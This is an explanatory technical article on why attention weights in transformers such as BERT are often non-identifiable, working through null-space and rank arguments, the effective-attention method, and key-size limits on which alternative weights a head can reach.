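# Non-identifiable attention weights in transformers and the effective attention method

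## What an attention head computes and what it means for its weights to be identifiable

A transformer is a neural network that splits a text into a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and most language models since then use some form of it. Its central operation, attention, is carried out by many components called attention heads. For each token, a head computes a set of weights over the tokens of the text and uses them to average information from those tokens. For texts of moderate length, many other sets of weights would give exactly the same output, and *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) calls such weights non-identifiable. This complicates the natural reading of the weights,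 which are positive and sum to one, as shares of importance. The paper proposes "effective attention", which subtracts the part of the weights that has no influence on the output.

The question of identifiability arose because researchers often display attention weights as a heatmap and treat the most heavily weighted words as the reasons for a prediction. *Attention Is All You Need* encouraged this practice by suggesting that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models". Jain and Wallace disputed it in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), in part because they could construct very different weights that gave nearly the same prediction. They worked mainly with recurrent networks, an older design that processes words in order. Wiegreffe and Pinter contested their argument in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). Brunner and colleagues studied the question in transformers, where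 linear algebra can answer part of it exactly.

### The parts of one attention head

The standard example is BERT, a language model from Google (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, *BERT*, 2018). Its smaller version, BERT-base, has 12 layers of 12 heads each, 144 in all, and about 110 million parameters. Each token has a vector of 768 numbers, and each head works with shorter vectors of 768/12 = 64 numbers. The original transformer had 8 heads per layer and vectors of 512 numbers, which also gives 64 per head.

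A token's embedding is the vector that represents it at the input to the first layer. In BERT, the embedding is the sum of three learned vectors: one for the token itself, one for its position, and one for the sentence it belongs to (BERT can take two sentences at once). BERT also adds special tokens that don't correspond to words: a classification token at the start of the text and separator tokens that mark where a sentence ends. These tokens have vectors and receive attention weights just as words do.

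Suppose the text has n tokens (several papers write d_s instead of n). The token vectors form the rows of a matrix E, which has n rows and 768 columns. A head multiplies E by three learned matrices, W^Q, W^K and W^V, to get a query, a key and a value vector for each token. The queries and keys have length d_k and determine the attention weights. The values have length d_v and are the vectors that the head mixes using those weights. In BERT-base, both lengths are 64.

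To find the weights for one token, the head computes the dot product of that token's query with the key of each of the n tokens, multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. It then divides each score by √d_k, which is 8 in BERT-base. Vaswani and colleagues added this division because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and feeding large scores into the next step would nearly stall training.

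That next step is the softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. For three tokens with scores 0, 0 and 0.69, the exponentials are 1, 1 and about 2. They total about 4, so the weights are about 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. The exponential of a finite score is always positive, so every weight is too, and the division makes the weights sum to one. These n weights form the attention row a for one token, and the rows for all n tokens form the head's attention matrix. A heatmap shows these raw attention weights. In BERT, a row covers the whole text. GPT-type models set the scores of later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, which gives those tokens a weight of zero.

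The head then mixes the values. If V is the value matrix, whose n rows are the tokens' value vectors, the head output for the token is the weighted sum

o = aV = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ.

Suppose the three tokens above have value vectors (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). With weights 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, the output is (0.5, 0) + (0, 0.5) + (0.5, 0.5) = (1, 1).

*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues, 2021) divides an attention head's computation into two phases. The first computes the attention weights from the queries and keys, and the second applies them to the values. This division is useful because the two phases use different learned matrices. W^Q and W^K determine which tokens the head draws on, and W^V determines what it takes from them.

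In BERT-base, a head output has 64 numbers and a token vector has 768, so one more step is needed. Vaswani and colleagues concatenate the outputs of all the heads in a layer and multiply the result by an output matrix, W^O. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) shows that this is equivalent to splitting W^O into one block per head (12 blocks of 64 rows and 768 columns), multiplying each head's output by its own block, and adding the results. Software uses the first form because a single large multiplication is faster. The second form shows each head's contribution as a separate term, so researchers can analyze one head at a time.

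The layer adds this sum to the token's existing vector. Elhage and colleagues call the accumulating vector the residual stream and describe it as the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. This description holds only approximately for BERT because it omits layer normalization, a rescaling that BERT applies after each addition. A feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately, and the layer adds that result too. The next layer starts from these new vectors, so from the second layer onwards, a token's vector already contains contributions from other tokens.

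| Object | Symbol | Size in BERT-base |
|---|---|---|
| Token vectors at the start of a layer | E | n × 768 |
| Queries and keys | Q, K | n × 64 each |
| Value matrix | V | n × 64 |
| Attention row for one token | a | 1 × n |
| Head output for one token | o = aV | 1 × 64 |
| The head's block of the output matrix | part of W^O | 64 × 768 |
| The head's contribution to the residual stream | o times the block | 1 × 768 |

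Only o passes from the head to the rest of the network, so replacing the row a with another row that has the same product aV would leave every later number in the model unchanged, including the final prediction.

### Rank, left null space and orthogonal projection

Three notions from linear algebra describe when such a replacement exists and what to do about it.

The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its rows that can be chosen so that none is a combination of the others. A matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) has rank 1 because the second row is twice the first, while a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (0, 1) has rank 2. Rank cannot exceed the number of rows or the number of columns, so a value matrix in BERT-base, which has 64 columns, has rank at most 64, however long the text. In the three-token example, V has rank 2 because (1, 1) is half the sum of (2, 0) and (0, 2).

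The left null space of V is the set of all row vectors x of length n for which xV = 0. In the example, x = (1, 1, −2) is in this space because (2, 0) + (0, 2) − 2·(1, 1) = (0, 0). The only other vectors in it are multiples of this one. The dimension of the left null space is the number of rows of V minus its rank, here 3 − 2 = 1.

Adding such a row to the attention weights does not change the output, since (a + x)V = aV + xV = aV. For example, adding 0.15 times (1, 1, −2) to the weights (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) gives (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), and the output is still (1, 1). A heatmap would shade the third token most heavily under the original weights and least heavily under the new ones.

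In this example, the new weights still sum to one because the entries of (1, 1, −2) sum to zero. If the third value vector had been (2, 2), the null space would have consisted of the multiples of (1, 1, −1), whose entries sum to 1. Adding any nonzero multiple would have given weights that don't sum to one, which no softmax can produce. So besides requiring xV = 0, an alternative row must have entries that sum to one and are not negative. Brunner and colleagues proved that such rows always exist when the text is long enough.

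Papers differ slightly in the matrix they use. *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (2021) uses the left null space of V, as here. Brunner and colleagues, and later Bhardwaj and colleagues, first multiply V by the head's block of the output matrix and call the product T. Every vector in the left null space of V is also in the left null space of T, and the two null spaces are identical if the block has its full rank of 64.

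Orthogonal projection splits a row into a part along a given direction and a remainder at right angles to it. The projection of a onto x is x multiplied by (a·x)/(x·x), where the dot denotes the dot product. For the row (3, 1) and the direction (1, 1), the dot products are 4 and 2, so the projection is 2·(1, 1) = (2, 2). The remainder is (3, 1) − (2, 2) = (1, −1), which is at right angles to (1, 1) because their dot product is zero.

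The same calculation applies to the attention example. The dot product of (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) with (1, 1, −2) is −0.5, and that of (1, 1, −2) with itself is 6. The projection is therefore −1/12 times (1, 1, −2), and subtracting it leaves (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). For the alternative weights (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), the dot product is 0.4, the projection is 1/15 times (1, 1, −2), and the remainder is again (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The two attention rows therefore differ only in a part that doesn't affect the output. Effective attention is this remainder, computed for a null space that usually has many dimensions instead of one.

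### Identifiability, from biology to attention weights

The term was used earlier outside machine learning. Bellman and Åström (1970) introduced the concept in *On Structural Identifiability*, published in a journal of mathematical biology, to ask how much measurements of a system's inputs and outputs can reveal about its internal structure. They emphasized compartmental models, which represent, for example, a body as a set of compartments with a substance flowing between them at unknown rates. An experimenter who can inject the substance into one compartment and measure it there would want to know whether such measurements could ever determine all the rates.

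Jacquez and Greif (1985), in *Numerical Parameter Identifiability and Estimability*, ask whether error-free data would determine a model's parameters uniquely. One can answer this mathematically before collecting any data, and the answer holds for a particular model and experiment. A parameter that is identifiable in this sense can still be hard to estimate, for instance when its effect on the data closely resembles that of another parameter.

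Brunner and colleagues illustrate the idea with a regression that has two unknown coefficients,

y = x₁b₁ + x₂b₂,

and a single observation of y, x₁ and x₂. Suppose the observation is x₁ = 1, x₂ = 2 and y = 5. Then b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 2 fit perfectly, but so do 3 and 1, or 5 and 0. There is one equation for two unknowns, and more precise measurement would not help. The difference between any two solutions, such as (5, 0) − (1, 2) = (4, −2), contributes nothing to y, since 1·4 + 2·(−2) = 0. In other words, it belongs to a null space.

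A second observation with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 and y = 3 would leave b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 2 as the only solution. One with x₁ = 2, x₂ = 4 and y = 10 would add nothing, because it is the first observation doubled. The coefficients are identifiable exactly when the null space contains only zero, which depends on the rank of the observations rather than their number. The first observation alone still determines the combination b₁ + 2b₂, which equals 5. Jacquez and Greif call such combinations observational parameters.

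An attention head has the same form. The n weights in the row a correspond to the unknown coefficients, the value matrix V to the observed x's, and the head output o to y. Each of the d_v numbers in o gives one equation. Brunner and colleagues define a head's attention weights, for a given input, as identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely. Bhardwaj and colleagues likewise require the equation linking weights, values and output to have only one solution, but they consider only solutions that the first phase of the head could generate. For a 128-token text, a head in BERT-base gives 64 equations, plus the requirement that the weights sum to one, for 128 unknowns.

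Brunner and colleagues describe their use of the concept as an analogy and stress that it is limited, because attention weights depend on the input and are not model parameters. The parameters are the entries of matrices such as W^Q, W^K and W^V, which stay fixed after training. In the regression, more observations help because b₁ and b₂ are the same for every observation. A second text does not help identify the first text's attention weights, because the head computes a new row and new value vectors for it. The other rows of the same attention matrix do not help either, since each adds n unknowns along with its 64 equations.

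Software can print a transformer's attention weights for any text, so the weights are known even when they are non-identifiable. A biologist who finds a flow rate non-identifiable, by contrast, does not know the rate. For attention, non-identifiability means that the printed row of weights is one of many that would have led to the same output. It leaves open whether the model's parameters are unique.

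## Testing whether a head's weights are unique for a given input

Whether a head's attention weights are unique for a given text depends on the value vectors the head computes for it, and a single rank calculation can determine this. In BERT-base, knowing the text's length is often enough, because a result proved by Brunner and colleagues implies that for any text of 66 tokens or more, every attention row has infinitely many alternatives that are positive, sum to one and give the same head output. Their proof treats the weights as free to take any such values. Bhardwaj and colleagues later added the condition that the head's queries and keys must be able to produce the alternatives.

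### A three-token example

Suppose a head's value vectors have only one number each, so that d_v = 1, and a text has three tokens with values 0, 1 and 2. With the attention weights (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), the head output is

0.6·0 + 0.2·1 + 0.2·2 = 0.6.

The weights (0.7, 0, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6, 0) also give 0.6, even though the second token gets no weight in the first set and the most weight in the other.

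To find all the alternatives, look for rows x that change neither the output nor the sum of the weights. They must satisfy x₂ + 2x₃ = 0 and x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 0, which leaves only the multiples of (1, −2, 1). Adding t times this row to the original weights gives

(0.6 + t, 0.2 − 2t, 0.2 + t).

No entry is negative as long as t lies between −0.2 and 0.1, and the two ends of this range give the alternatives above. A softmax of finite scores never gives a weight of exactly zero, so it can produce only the weights strictly between these two alternatives, such as (0.65, 0.1, 0.25) at t = 0.05.

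The output still restricts the weights. The first token's weight must be between 0.4 and 0.7, the second's between 0 and 0.6, and the third's between 0 and 0.3. The output and the values alone don't determine whether the second or third token received more weight. For a longer text, linear programming (a standard method for maximizing or minimizing a quantity under linear constraints) gives the same kind of range for each token. These ranges are more informative than knowing only whether the weights are unique, because a row can have infinitely many alternatives that are all close to it.

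### The rank bound

Brunner and colleagues work with the matrix T = VH, where H is the head's block of the output matrix. H has d_v rows and, in BERT-base, 768 columns. Each row of T is a linear combination of the rows of H, so the rank of T is at most d_v. T also has only n rows, so its rank is at most the smaller of n and d_v.

The dimension of the left null space is n minus the rank, so it is at least n − d_v.

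The left null space of T always contains that of V, and the two are equal if the rows of H are independent (H then has full row rank). To see why, suppose xVH = 0 and let y = xV, a row of d_v numbers. Then yH = 0, so the rows of H, weighted by the entries of y, sum to zero. If those rows are independent, every entry of y must be zero, so xV = 0. If the rows of H are not independent, multiplying by H removes some differences between head outputs. The null space of T is then larger than that of V, and the head's contribution to the residual stream determines the weights even less well than its output does.

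### Weights that are positive and sum to one

In the three-token example, the left null space of V has two dimensions, because the first token has value 0 and its weight can change without affecting the output. Requiring the weights to sum to one leaves only one dimension.

To include this requirement, Brunner and colleagues add a column of ones to V. A row vector x satisfies x[V, 1] = 0 exactly when xV = 0 and the entries of x sum to zero. Since [V, 1] has d_v + 1 columns, its rank is at most d_v + 1, and its left null space has at least n − d_v − 1 dimensions. Naim and Asher therefore give n > d_v + 1 as the condition for non-identifiable weights in *On explaining with attention matrices* (2024), one token more than the n > d_v in Brunner and colleagues' summary. For BERT-base, with d_v = 64, the guaranteed dimensions are as follows.

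| Tokens in the text | Directions that preserve the output | Directions that also preserve the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0 | 0 |
| 65 | 1 | 0 |
| 66 | 2 | 1 |
| 128 | 64 | 63 |
| 512 | 448 | 447 |

Naim and Asher also assume that the head adds no bias, a fixed vector that many models add to every value vector. The last column of the table is the same with or without a bias, because a bias b adds b times the sum of the entries of x to the product xV, and that sum is zero for every direction x counted in the column.

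The new weights must also be nonnegative. Let x be any nonzero vector in the left null space of [V, 1]. Its entries sum to zero, so some are negative, and adding a large multiple of x to the weights would make those tokens' weights negative. But softmax makes every weight in a positive, so adding a small enough positive multiple keeps them all positive. For each negative entry xᵢ, the weight of token i reaches zero when the multiple equals aᵢ/|xᵢ|. The largest permissible multiple is the smallest of these ratios, which is positive, and every multiple between zero and this limit gives a different valid row with the same output.

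The same argument gives an exact test for a particular text:

1. Run the model and take the head's value vectors for the n tokens.
2. Append a 1 to each vector and compute the rank of the resulting matrix.
3. If the rank is less than n, the weights are not unique. If it equals n, they are.

When the text has more than d_v + 1 tokens, the head's weights are not unique, and the calculation only shows how many dimensions the alternatives have. For shorter texts, the calculation is needed to tell whether the weights are unique, because the bound gives only the minimum dimension of the null space.

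The test also depends on how many tokens each row covers. *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* states the condition in terms of BERT's maximum input length of 512, but a 40-token text has only 40 weights per row, and its rows may well be unique. In a GPT-type model, the row for the tenth token covers only ten tokens, however long the text becomes, so some early rows can be unique even when later ones are not.

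When the rank equals n, the value vectors are affinely independent, which means that two different sets of weights that each sum to one, even with negative weights allowed, always give different weighted sums. At most d_v + 1 vectors of length d_v can have this property. *Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to reconstruct an attention layer from its responses to chosen inputs. For a single head, it uses an input with affinely independent tokens, so the output determines the attention weights exactly if the matrix that turns tokens into outputs is known and has full rank.

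### Attention concentrated on one token

The smallest weights limit the size of the permissible step. If a token has weight 0.001 and moving along x would reduce it, the step must be tiny. Brunner and colleagues therefore single out rows that are almost one-hot, where one token has nearly all the weight. Such a row always has alternatives, but they may all be very close to it.

In the three-token example, the weights (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) give an output of 0.03. The alternatives that give the same output range from (0.97, 0.03, 0) to (0.985, 0, 0.015). The first token receives at least 97% of the attention in all of them, so their heatmaps would look much the same.

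However, a head's weights can be far from unique even when they are concentrated on one token. The weights (0.01, 0.98, 0.01), which are almost entirely on the second token, give an output of 1. So do the weights (0.5, 0, 0.5), which put nothing on it. This is possible because the second token's value, 1, lies midway between the other two values. Brunner and colleagues show that a row that is exactly one-hot has an alternative only if there is a null direction whose only negative entry belongs to the attended token. The direction (1, −2, 1) has this form for the second token, but no multiple of it has this form for the first or third.

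A head's output is an average of value vectors with positive weights, so it lies in their convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains them all. *Normalized Attention Without Probability Cage* (2020) describes this region as a cage around the output. An output at a corner of the region can come only from full attention to the token at that corner (or to several tokens that share its value vector), while an output in the interior can usually come from many combinations of weights. A high weight on one token is therefore good evidence about which other weights could give the same output only if that token's value vector is at a corner.

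### Reproducing an output with few tokens

The scaling argument also shows how to remove tokens. Moving the row along a null direction until a weight reaches zero removes that token without changing the output. If more than d_v + 1 tokens remain, there is another null direction among them, so the step can be repeated until at most d_v + 1 tokens have any weight.

By Carathéodory's theorem (1911), any point in the convex hull of a set of points in d dimensions is a weighted average of at most d + 1 of them. A head in BERT-base averages 64-dimensional value vectors, so 65 tokens are always enough to reproduce its output exactly. In a text of 512 tokens, one can therefore give at least 447 tokens a weight of zero and adjust the other weights so that the output stays the same.

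The set of remaining tokens is not unique either. In the three-token example, d_v + 1 = 2, and two tokens are enough to reproduce the output. They can be the first and third, with weights 0.7 and 0.3, or the first and second, with weights 0.4 and 0.6. Both pairs give exactly the same output, though one omits the second token and the other omits the third. So finding a short list of tokens that accounts for a head's whole output does not show that the head relied on those tokens rather than others.

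Choosing the most heavily weighted tokens for such a list can make a model much less accurate. Gupta and Berant (2021), in *Value-aware Approximate Attention*, tested this choice with a version of RoBERTa, a model closely related to BERT, that they trained further on sequences of 4,096 tokens. With its normal attention, the model got 24.2% of masked words wrong. When each row kept only its 65 largest weights, rescaled to sum to one, the error rose to 43.5%. With the best choice of 65 tokens and weights, the error would stay at 24.2%, since by Carathéodory's theorem every head output would be the same as before. Finding that choice requires computing the full output first, so Gupta and Berant use it to measure what 65 tokens can express, not to save computation.

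The gap was much smaller in their other experiment. They trained a six-layer model to predict the next word in sequences of 512 tokens and measured its perplexity, where lower is better. Keeping the 65 largest weights raised perplexity only from 30.5 to 33.5. The dimensions alone guarantee that 65 sufficient tokens exist, but how well the heaviest tokens can replace the rest has to be measured in each model.

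### Measuring the rank

The proof gives an upper bound on the rank of T, so a head could in principle have a much lower rank and many more alternative sets of weights. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured the rank in a small model they trained to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. The model had a single transformer layer with 8 heads and value vectors of 64 numbers. For each length n, they took 100 reviews with at least n tokens, cut them to exactly n, and computed the rank of T in the first head.

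Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a calculated matrix almost never has exactly dependent rows. The usual remedy is to compute the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it acts in each of a set of perpendicular directions, and count those above a threshold. For texts of up to 512 tokens, Bhardwaj and colleagues set the threshold at about 0.006% of the largest singular value.

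The rank equaled the text length up to 64 tokens and stayed at 64 for longer texts. The null space was therefore as small as the theory allows, with zero dimensions for texts of up to 64 tokens and one more for each additional token. The measurement covers only one head of a one-layer classifier, so it does not establish the same for all of BERT's heads. Because the threshold is low, a direction just above it counts towards the rank even though changing the weights along it would hardly alter the output. The weights could therefore be poorly determined in practice, even for texts where they are unique by this test.

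### Why similar tokens lower the rank

The simplest cause of a lower rank is repetition. If two tokens have the same value vector, shifting attention weight from one to the other doesn't change the head's output, because the row with 1 and −1 at those two tokens and 0 elsewhere lies in the null space. This can happen in a text of any length. In BERT's first layer, the position vectors usually keep repeated words from having identical value vectors. In a model that doesn't add position vectors to its embeddings, every occurrence of a word has the same value vector in the first layer, so the rank cannot exceed the number of distinct tokens.

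A head's weights are not unique if one value vector is a combination of others, as 1 is the average of 0 and 2 in the example, even if all the tokens are different. If a vector is only close to such a combination, the rank does not drop, but moving weight among those tokens changes the output very little.

Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that this happens in real text. They built a variant of their classifier with value vectors of 512 numbers, so the bound alone would allow unique weights up to the maximum length of 512 tokens. The rank matched the length only up to about 380 tokens. They attribute the shortfall to the similar meanings of words that occur together, which make it more likely, as a text grows, that some token's vector is a combination of others. This is plausible, but they did not measure how similar the tokens were or compare reviews with more and less repetition.

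### Models with long contexts

Recent language models process far longer texts than BERT. *Inference Time Context Sparsity* (Joshi, Dixit et al., 2026) restates the result for these models. Different attention rows over N tokens can always give different outputs only if the head's value vectors have at least N − 1 entries, which is about a million entries for a context of a million tokens. For shorter value vectors, the paper's theorem shows that some pair of rows gives the same output, while the scaling argument of Brunner and colleagues shows the stronger result that every row produced by a softmax shares its output with other rows.

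One of the models they study is Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, which they test on texts of about 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. A head's weights over 32,000 tokens can be unique only if its value vectors have at least 31,999 numbers. Even with 1,024 numbers, sixteen times as many as in BERT-base, the set of alternative weights would have at least 30,975 dimensions. Any plausible difference in head size is therefore negligible at these text lengths.

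How one applies the test depends on the model's design. Qwen3.5 combines ordinary attention with linear attention, which summarizes the earlier text in a state of fixed size, and the test as given here applies only to the ordinary attention layers. In some layers of Gemma 3, each token attends only to a window of nearby tokens, so n is the number of tokens in that window. In many models, several heads, typically four, share one set of keys and values. Those heads have the same value matrix and therefore the same left null space, so one rank calculation is enough for all of them.

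Joshi and colleagues conclude that attending to every token is unsuitable for long texts. The theorem by itself gives only weak support for this, because a head needs to pass on a useful average, not a record of its weights. Their experiments are better evidence. While Qwen3.5-27B generated its answers, they restricted each row to a small set of tokens with the largest weights. Using one token in fifty lowered benchmark scores by at most about two points. On a hard set of retrieval tasks at 32,000 tokens, the model came close to its normal score with only four chosen tokens, plus 64 that were always kept.

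When an attention row is restricted to 68 tokens, the theorem guarantees alternative weights over those tokens only if the value vectors have fewer than 67 numbers. A model that attends to few tokens can therefore have unique weights over the tokens it uses, even in a very long text.

### Inferring weights from a head, a layer or a prediction

The proof concerns the output of one head. If alternative weights preserve this output, they also preserve the final prediction. However, even when a head's output uniquely determines its weights, it may be impossible to recover them from anything later in the network.

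The layer's output here means the sum of the heads' contributions for one token. In BERT-base, this sum has 768 numbers, as many as the twelve head outputs combined (12 × 64). If the full output matrix has rank 768, one can recover each head's output from the sum, so the layer's output determines the weights if and only if the separate head outputs do.

This is no longer true of the variant with value vectors of 512 numbers. Bhardwaj and colleagues add the outputs of its eight heads, which reduces 8 × 512 numbers to 512. For a text of n tokens, the eight heads have 8n weights for each token. The layer's output provides 512 equations, and the requirement that each head's weights sum to 1 provides eight more. The weights can therefore be unique only if n is at most 65, the same limit as in their standard model. The wider value vectors help to identify the weights only when each head's output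 can be observed separately.

A prediction contains even less information about the weights than the head's output does. A film-review classifier produces a single probability, and one number cannot determine even one row of weights over three or more tokens. The alternative weights in Jain and Wallace's experiments only had to give nearly the same prediction, so they could change the head's output considerably. Naim and Asher describe the result of Brunner and colleagues as one about weights that yield the same prediction. This is correct for the alternative weights in that result, because they leave the head's output unchanged and therefore the prediction too. But a rank of n shows only that the head's output determines the weights, and different weights might still give the same prediction.

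Other texts can help determine a head's weights for a given text, because the same query and key matrices produce the weights for every text. Sarangi and colleagues use this for a single head. They begin with inputs of one token, for which the softmax always gives a weight of 1, so the output depends only on the value and output matrices. Once they know the product of these matrices, they use an input with affinely independent tokens to recover a set of attention weights. The logarithms of the ratios between these weights give the combined query and key matrix. With that matrix, they can calculate the head's weights for any text, including texts too long for their own output to determine them.

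*Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* (Konda, 2026) proves a related result for stacks of single-head attention layers in which every token attends to all the others. Apart from exceptional cases, the outputs on all possible inputs determine the combined matrices that produce the attention scores in every layer. In one kind of exceptional case, a layer makes all the token vectors equal, so any weights in the later layers give the same output.

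Both results concern networks without the feed-forward layers and normalization of a full transformer, and Konda finds that recovering the matrices becomes very delicate as layers are added. One method uses the derivatives of the network's output at an input of zero. For a single softmax layer, third-order derivatives are enough, but with four layers, derivatives below the 55th order contain no information about the last layer's scores.

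## Testing whether the model could have produced the alternative weights

Alternative weights can be positive, sum to one and give the same output, yet be impossible for a head of the model's size to compute. In BERT-base, a head computes its weights from queries and keys of only 64 numbers each. Bhardwaj and colleagues object that Brunner and colleagues' proof ignores this limit, and they count only reachable alternatives, meaning those that some set of queries and keys would produce. The limit excludes most alternatives for a long text, but at BERT's dimensions a large family of reachable ones remains. A dimension count suggests that this family would disappear if the key vectors had at most half as many numbers as the value vectors.

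### How the key size limits the weights

The key size limits which n rows can occur together in an attention matrix, because every token's query is compared with the same n keys. It doesn't limit any single row, since for any positive weights and any nonzero query, one can choose keys that give exactly those weights. If queries and keys had one number each, for example, every row would have to rank the tokens in the order of their keys or in the reverse order. One token could not give the most weight to A, then B, then C while another gave the most to B, then A, then C.

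The test for a whole attention matrix works backwards through the softmax. The logarithm of a weight is its score minus a constant shared by the whole row. Taking logarithms and subtracting each row's first entry from the rest of the row removes the constant and leaves differences between scores. The model could have produced the attention matrix if and only if the matrix of these differences has rank at most d_k.

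For example, suppose the attention weights have rows (1/7, 4/7, 2/7) and (1/21, 16/21, 4/21). If we take base-2 logarithms and subtract each row's first entry, we get (0, 2, 1) and (0, 4, 2). The second row of differences is twice the first, so their rank is 1, and one-dimensional keys can produce both rows of weights.

Subtracting each row's first entry always leaves a column of zeros, so the rank is at most n − 1. Every positive attention matrix is therefore reachable if n is at most d_k + 1. In BERT-base, the rank limit first rules out some matrices at 66 tokens, which is also the shortest length at which every row is certain to have alternative weights.

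### The argument before and after the softmax

Bhardwaj and colleagues begin with a simpler head that uses the scores directly as weights, without a softmax. They prove that its weights are not identifiable when the text has more tokens than the value vectors have dimensions, even with the limit on rank. Their construction in effect keeps the queries and changes the keys. The scores are the product QKᵀ (the scaling by √d_k makes no difference), and Kᵀ has d_k rows of n numbers. Adding a vector from the left null space of V to each row gives new scores Q(Kᵀ + M), where the rows of M are the added vectors and so MV = 0. The output is unchanged because QMV = 0, and the new scores still come from keys of length d_k.

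This construction fails with a softmax, because adding to the scores multiplies the weights instead of adding to them. For an arbitrary alternative, the matrix of log differences can have rank n − 1, so a head is guaranteed to be able to produce it only if n is at most d_k + 1. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that a model cannot always produce Brunner and colleagues' alternative weights, and they hypothesize that weights become more identifiable as d_k decreases.

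They tested this on IMDB film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens, using a classifier with d_k = 64. For each review, they generated 1,000 alternative attention matrices by adding to each row a random combination of vectors that leave the head's output and the row's sum unchanged, scaled so that no weight became negative. They then took the logarithm of each matrix, subtracted its first column from every column and computed the rank. Every matrix had full rank, which is at least 65 for reviews of this length, so the head could not have produced any of them because its rank is limited to 64.

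The experiment shows that a typical alternative is unreachable, but not that all of them are. Low-rank matrices are a vanishingly small part of all matrices, as a line is of a square. A point chosen at random in the square will almost never fall on the line, although the line contains infinitely many points. Random sampling would therefore have given the same result whether or not reachable alternatives existed.

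### Changing only the query

The question is easier to settle when the keys and values are fixed and only one token's query can change. This is true of a translation model's heads that attend from the translation to the source sentence, because the source sentence alone determines their keys and values. The derivation and dimension counts that follow are original calculations, not published results.

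Suppose the query changes by a small amount δ. The score of token j changes by δ·k_j/√d_k, and its weight changes by

a_j δ·(k_j − k̄)/√d_k,

where k̄ is the average key under the current attention weights. Adding up the effects on the output gives a change of δC/√d_k, where

C = Σ a_j (k_j − k̄)ᵀ(v_j − v̄)

and v̄ is the average value vector, which is the head output itself. C is the covariance of keys and values, weighted by attention, and has d_k rows and d_v columns. If its rows are independent, every small change of the query changes the output, so no other reachable weights near the current ones give the same output. This requires d_k to be at most d_v. When it is, and the text has more than d_k tokens, independent rows are the general case. When d_k is larger than d_v, some directions of change always leave the output the same to first order.

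More distant alternatives can still exist. Suppose three tokens have keys 0, 2 and 1 and values 0, 1 and 2. A query of 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) gives the weights (1/7, 4/7, 2/7) from the earlier example and an output of 8/7. A query twice as large gives the weights (1/21, 16/21, 4/21), which also produce an output of 8/7. Between these two queries, the output rises to about 1.155 and then falls. At the turning point, the covariance is zero, and a small change in the query has no first-order effect on the output. The weights at each of the two queries are therefore unique among nearby weights but not among all weights that these keys can produce.

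### Changing the keys as well

Bhardwaj and colleagues let both queries and keys vary, which allows many more alternatives. To count them, start with the reachable attention matrices. Each corresponds to a matrix of log differences with n rows, n − 1 columns that can be nonzero, and rank d_k. One can choose d_k of its rows freely, which takes d_k(n − 1) numbers. Each of the other n − d_k rows is a combination of these, which takes d_k numbers per row. The total is

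d_k(n − 1) + d_k(n − d_k) = d_k(2n − 1 − d_k).

Keeping every token's output the same imposes n·d_v equations. If they are independent, the reachable alternatives form a family of

d_k(2n − 1 − d_k) − n·d_v

dimensions. For 128 tokens and d_k = d_v = 64, this is 12,224 − 8,192 = 4,032. Without the limit from queries and keys, the 128 rows have 63 free directions each, or 8,064 in all. The limit therefore removes half of the dimensions.

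Constructing the alternative weights confirms the figure of 4,032. If each token's covariance matrix C is invertible, then after any small change to the keys, a small change to each token's query can restore its output exactly. Adding the same vector to every key doesn't affect the softmax, so the remaining changes to the keys have 127 × 64 = 8,128 degrees of freedom. Of these, 64 × 64 = 4,096 correspond to linear transformations of the keys that the queries can undo without changing the weights. Subtracting them leaves 4,032.

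The next table applies the formula to other key sizes, still with 128 tokens and d_v = 64.

| Key size d_k | Dimensions of the reachable attention matrices | Dimensions that also preserve every output |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3,824 | none expected |
| 32 | 7,136 | none expected |
| 38 | 8,246 | 54 |
| 48 | 9,936 | 1,744 |
| 64 | 12,224 | 4,032 |
| 96 | 15,264 | 7,072 |
| 127 or more | 16,256 | 8,064 |

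At d_k = 32, there are 1,056 more equations than free dimensions. This surplus is the same for every text length, because when keys are half as long as the value vectors, each additional token adds 64 free dimensions and 64 equations. "None expected" is not a proof, since the equations might be dependent for a particular text, and isolated alternatives might exist far from the actual weights, as in the three-token example. The count still supports Bhardwaj and colleagues' postulate that shorter keys make the weights more identifiable, but it contradicts the stronger reading of their experiment, that a standard head could not have produced any alternative.

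When d_k = d_v, the reachable share of the dimensions is d_k/n, which falls from a half at 128 tokens to an eighth at 512. An eighth is still 28,608 dimensions. These numbers don't measure how far the alternatives are from the actual weights. If a token attends almost entirely to a few others, its covariance matrix is close to singular, and its query can compensate for only very small changes in the keys.

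### Shorter keys and what they cost

Shortening the keys is the first of two remedies that Bhardwaj and colleagues propose. They tried key sizes (d_k) from 1 to 256 in one-layer classifiers on ten text classification datasets, keeping the value vectors at size 64. Accuracy on IMDB was 0.884 with d_k = 1, 0.803 with the usual 64 and 0.755 with 256. At d_k = 32, where the count predicts no nearby alternatives, the standard model was at least as accurate as at 64 on nine of the ten datasets. On the tenth, TREC, a small set of questions sorted by type, accuracy fell from 0.786 to 0.764.

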